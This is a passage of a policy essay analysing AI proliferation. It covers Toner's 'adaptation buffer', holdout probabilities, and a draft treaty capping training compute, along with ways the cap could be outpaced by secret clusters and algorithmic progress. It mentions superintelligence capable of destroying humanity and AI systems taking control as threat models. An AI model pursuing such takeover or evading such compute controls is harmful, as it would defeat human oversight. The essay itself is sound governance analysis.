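In a race for advantage, relative position matters more than absolute capability. A government that fears a rival's military lead wants to know who is close to the best systems, and a company deciding whether to stay in an agreement wants to know who could overtake it. Releasing a model two years behind the frontier hardly changes the order at the top, but releasing one close to the frontier would give everyone else much of the leaders' advantage at once. Toner also thinks export controls are better suited to preserving a lead, because they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of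 thousands of chips even though they can't stop somebody from putting eight in a basement.

A superintelligence that nobody can control is harder to classify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is a fixed level of capability. But if nobody has reached that level yet, the first developer to do so will probably be near the frontier, so the frontier-relative count matters most at first. If the compute needed to build such a system then fell, as it has for other abilities, the number of developers who could build one would grow every year.

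### Do defences improve in time?

An optimist could reply that a holdout well behind the frontier does little damage because defenders have had time to prepare. Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so operators of power grids and water systems can improve their security, and software companies can use the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Governments can require checks on orders of synthetic DNA, prepare vaccines and stockpile protective equipment.

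Toner prefers this to trying to indefinitely prevent a dangerous ability from spreading, which she thinks would fail and would require ever more intrusive surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

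Toner still supports limited efforts to delay the spread. Companies now keep their newest models private, and comparable open models appear months or years later. She values this buffer because it gives defenders more time. Better forecasts of dangerous abilities would also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. In 2025, she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

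On this view, the date of the first release matters more than whether there will ever be one. Suppose developers reach a dangerous ability one after another, and each has a 5% probability of publishing it. The chance that at least one has published passes 50% with the fourteenth developer. If the probability is 20% instead, it passes 50% with the fourth. The length of the buffer depends on how quickly that many developers catch up and how long each takes to publish. If the first developer to reach the ability publishes immediately, there is no buffer, so even someone who trusts in adaptation has reason to care about holdouts near the frontier.

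Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and she doubts that society would cope well. The buffer for a single threat could also be too short, or the necessary defences too difficult. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She doesn't apply the argument to the risk that AI systems themselves take control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

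The draft treaty is more pessimistic. It argues that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attackers so strongly that defence is impractical. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, there will probably be a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet strengthened. The disagreement is partly about how fast defenders can act. In July 2026, AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is long enough to fix many known faults in widely used software but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

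### A cap on training compute

The gap between the two forecasts depends on the leaders continuing to grow. If the leader obeys a cap, a follower that keeps growing gets closer to it.

Suppose an agreement in mid-2025 had capped every training run at the size of Grok-3, while the smaller developers on Epoch's list continued to triple their compute every year. The largest run would stay at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and a tenth of it at 4.6×10^25. Zhipu, ByteDance, Mistral and Nvidia would pass the lower figure within a year, and Aramco, Huawei and Inflection within two.

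| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers within a factor of ten of the largest run | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Chance of at least one holdout, with p at 5% | 23% | 37% | 46% |

Some of these companies would probably have given up before then, but newcomers could replace them. Under a cap the frontier stays constant, so the frontier-relative threshold, which is a tenth of the frontier, becomes a fixed threshold. The number of developers above it then grows for the same reason.

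The draft treaty sets a far lower cap, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

Under such a treaty, "the frontier" could mean the largest run ever or the largest run allowed. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and a tenth of that is 50 times the legal limit. Anyone who newly trained at that scale would be a non-signatory or in breach of the treaty. A tenth of the largest permitted run is 10^23 FLOP. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could complete 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so they would need about ten weeks for 10^23. The group close to the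 permitted frontier would therefore include anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips and approval for the run.

According to the draft, outsiders would catch up quickly if only the leaders stopped. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they show why a forecast based on today's leaders would soon be out of date, because as each leading country stops, the developers behind it become the most likely holdouts.

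How fast outsiders grow depends on whether they can get chips. Besides imposing export controls, the draft's signatories could act against a state that tried to build superintelligence. If these measures worked, the number of capable outsiders might hardly grow. But the signatories would keep their own chips in monitored facilities and could resume large runs if they withdrew. The draft acknowledges that this might leave others little time to respond. A forecast for a compute cap should therefore count signatories with large clusters as potential holdouts too.

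Under a cap on compute, better methods can also raise what a permitted run can achieve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a run at the 10^24 limit could, in less than six years, match what a Grok 4-sized run achieves with today's methods. At a sixfold rate, it would take three and a half years. At the threefold rate, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would also have to fall threefold a year, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the invention of the Transformer reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress.

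The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. The draft gives its technical body a similar power. The body's head could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would last more than thirty days only if the United States and China approved it.

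Checking that nobody does banned research is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 types of mechanism that could help, but doesn't specify which research to restrict. The draft notes that researchers need compute to test ideas, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people currently have the skills to advance the frontier. Both limits make checking easier. If AI systems come to do more of the research, which the draft describes as likely, a secret project would need fewer of these people.

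No cap would affect models already public. The draft estimates that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. It is meant only to prevent large modifications to these models, not their continued use. For any ability they already have, the chance of a holdout is 100%, however many developers sign.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

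| Question | Definition to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many models will a regulator have to supervise? | Fixed compute threshold, counting models | Developers may not disclose their compute |
| Will anyone publish a model with a weapon-relevant ability? | Fixed-capability threshold | The compute needed keeps falling, so N is hard to estimate |
| How long will defenders have to prepare? | Time from the first model with the ability to the first open release | A single early release can end the period |
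| Could an outsider overtake the leaders, or publish a model close to their best? | Frontier-relative threshold, measured in ability where possible | A change at the top alters the count for everyone |
| Who could exceed a cap on training compute? | Fixed threshold at the cap, plus a count of chips | Secret clusters and better methods |
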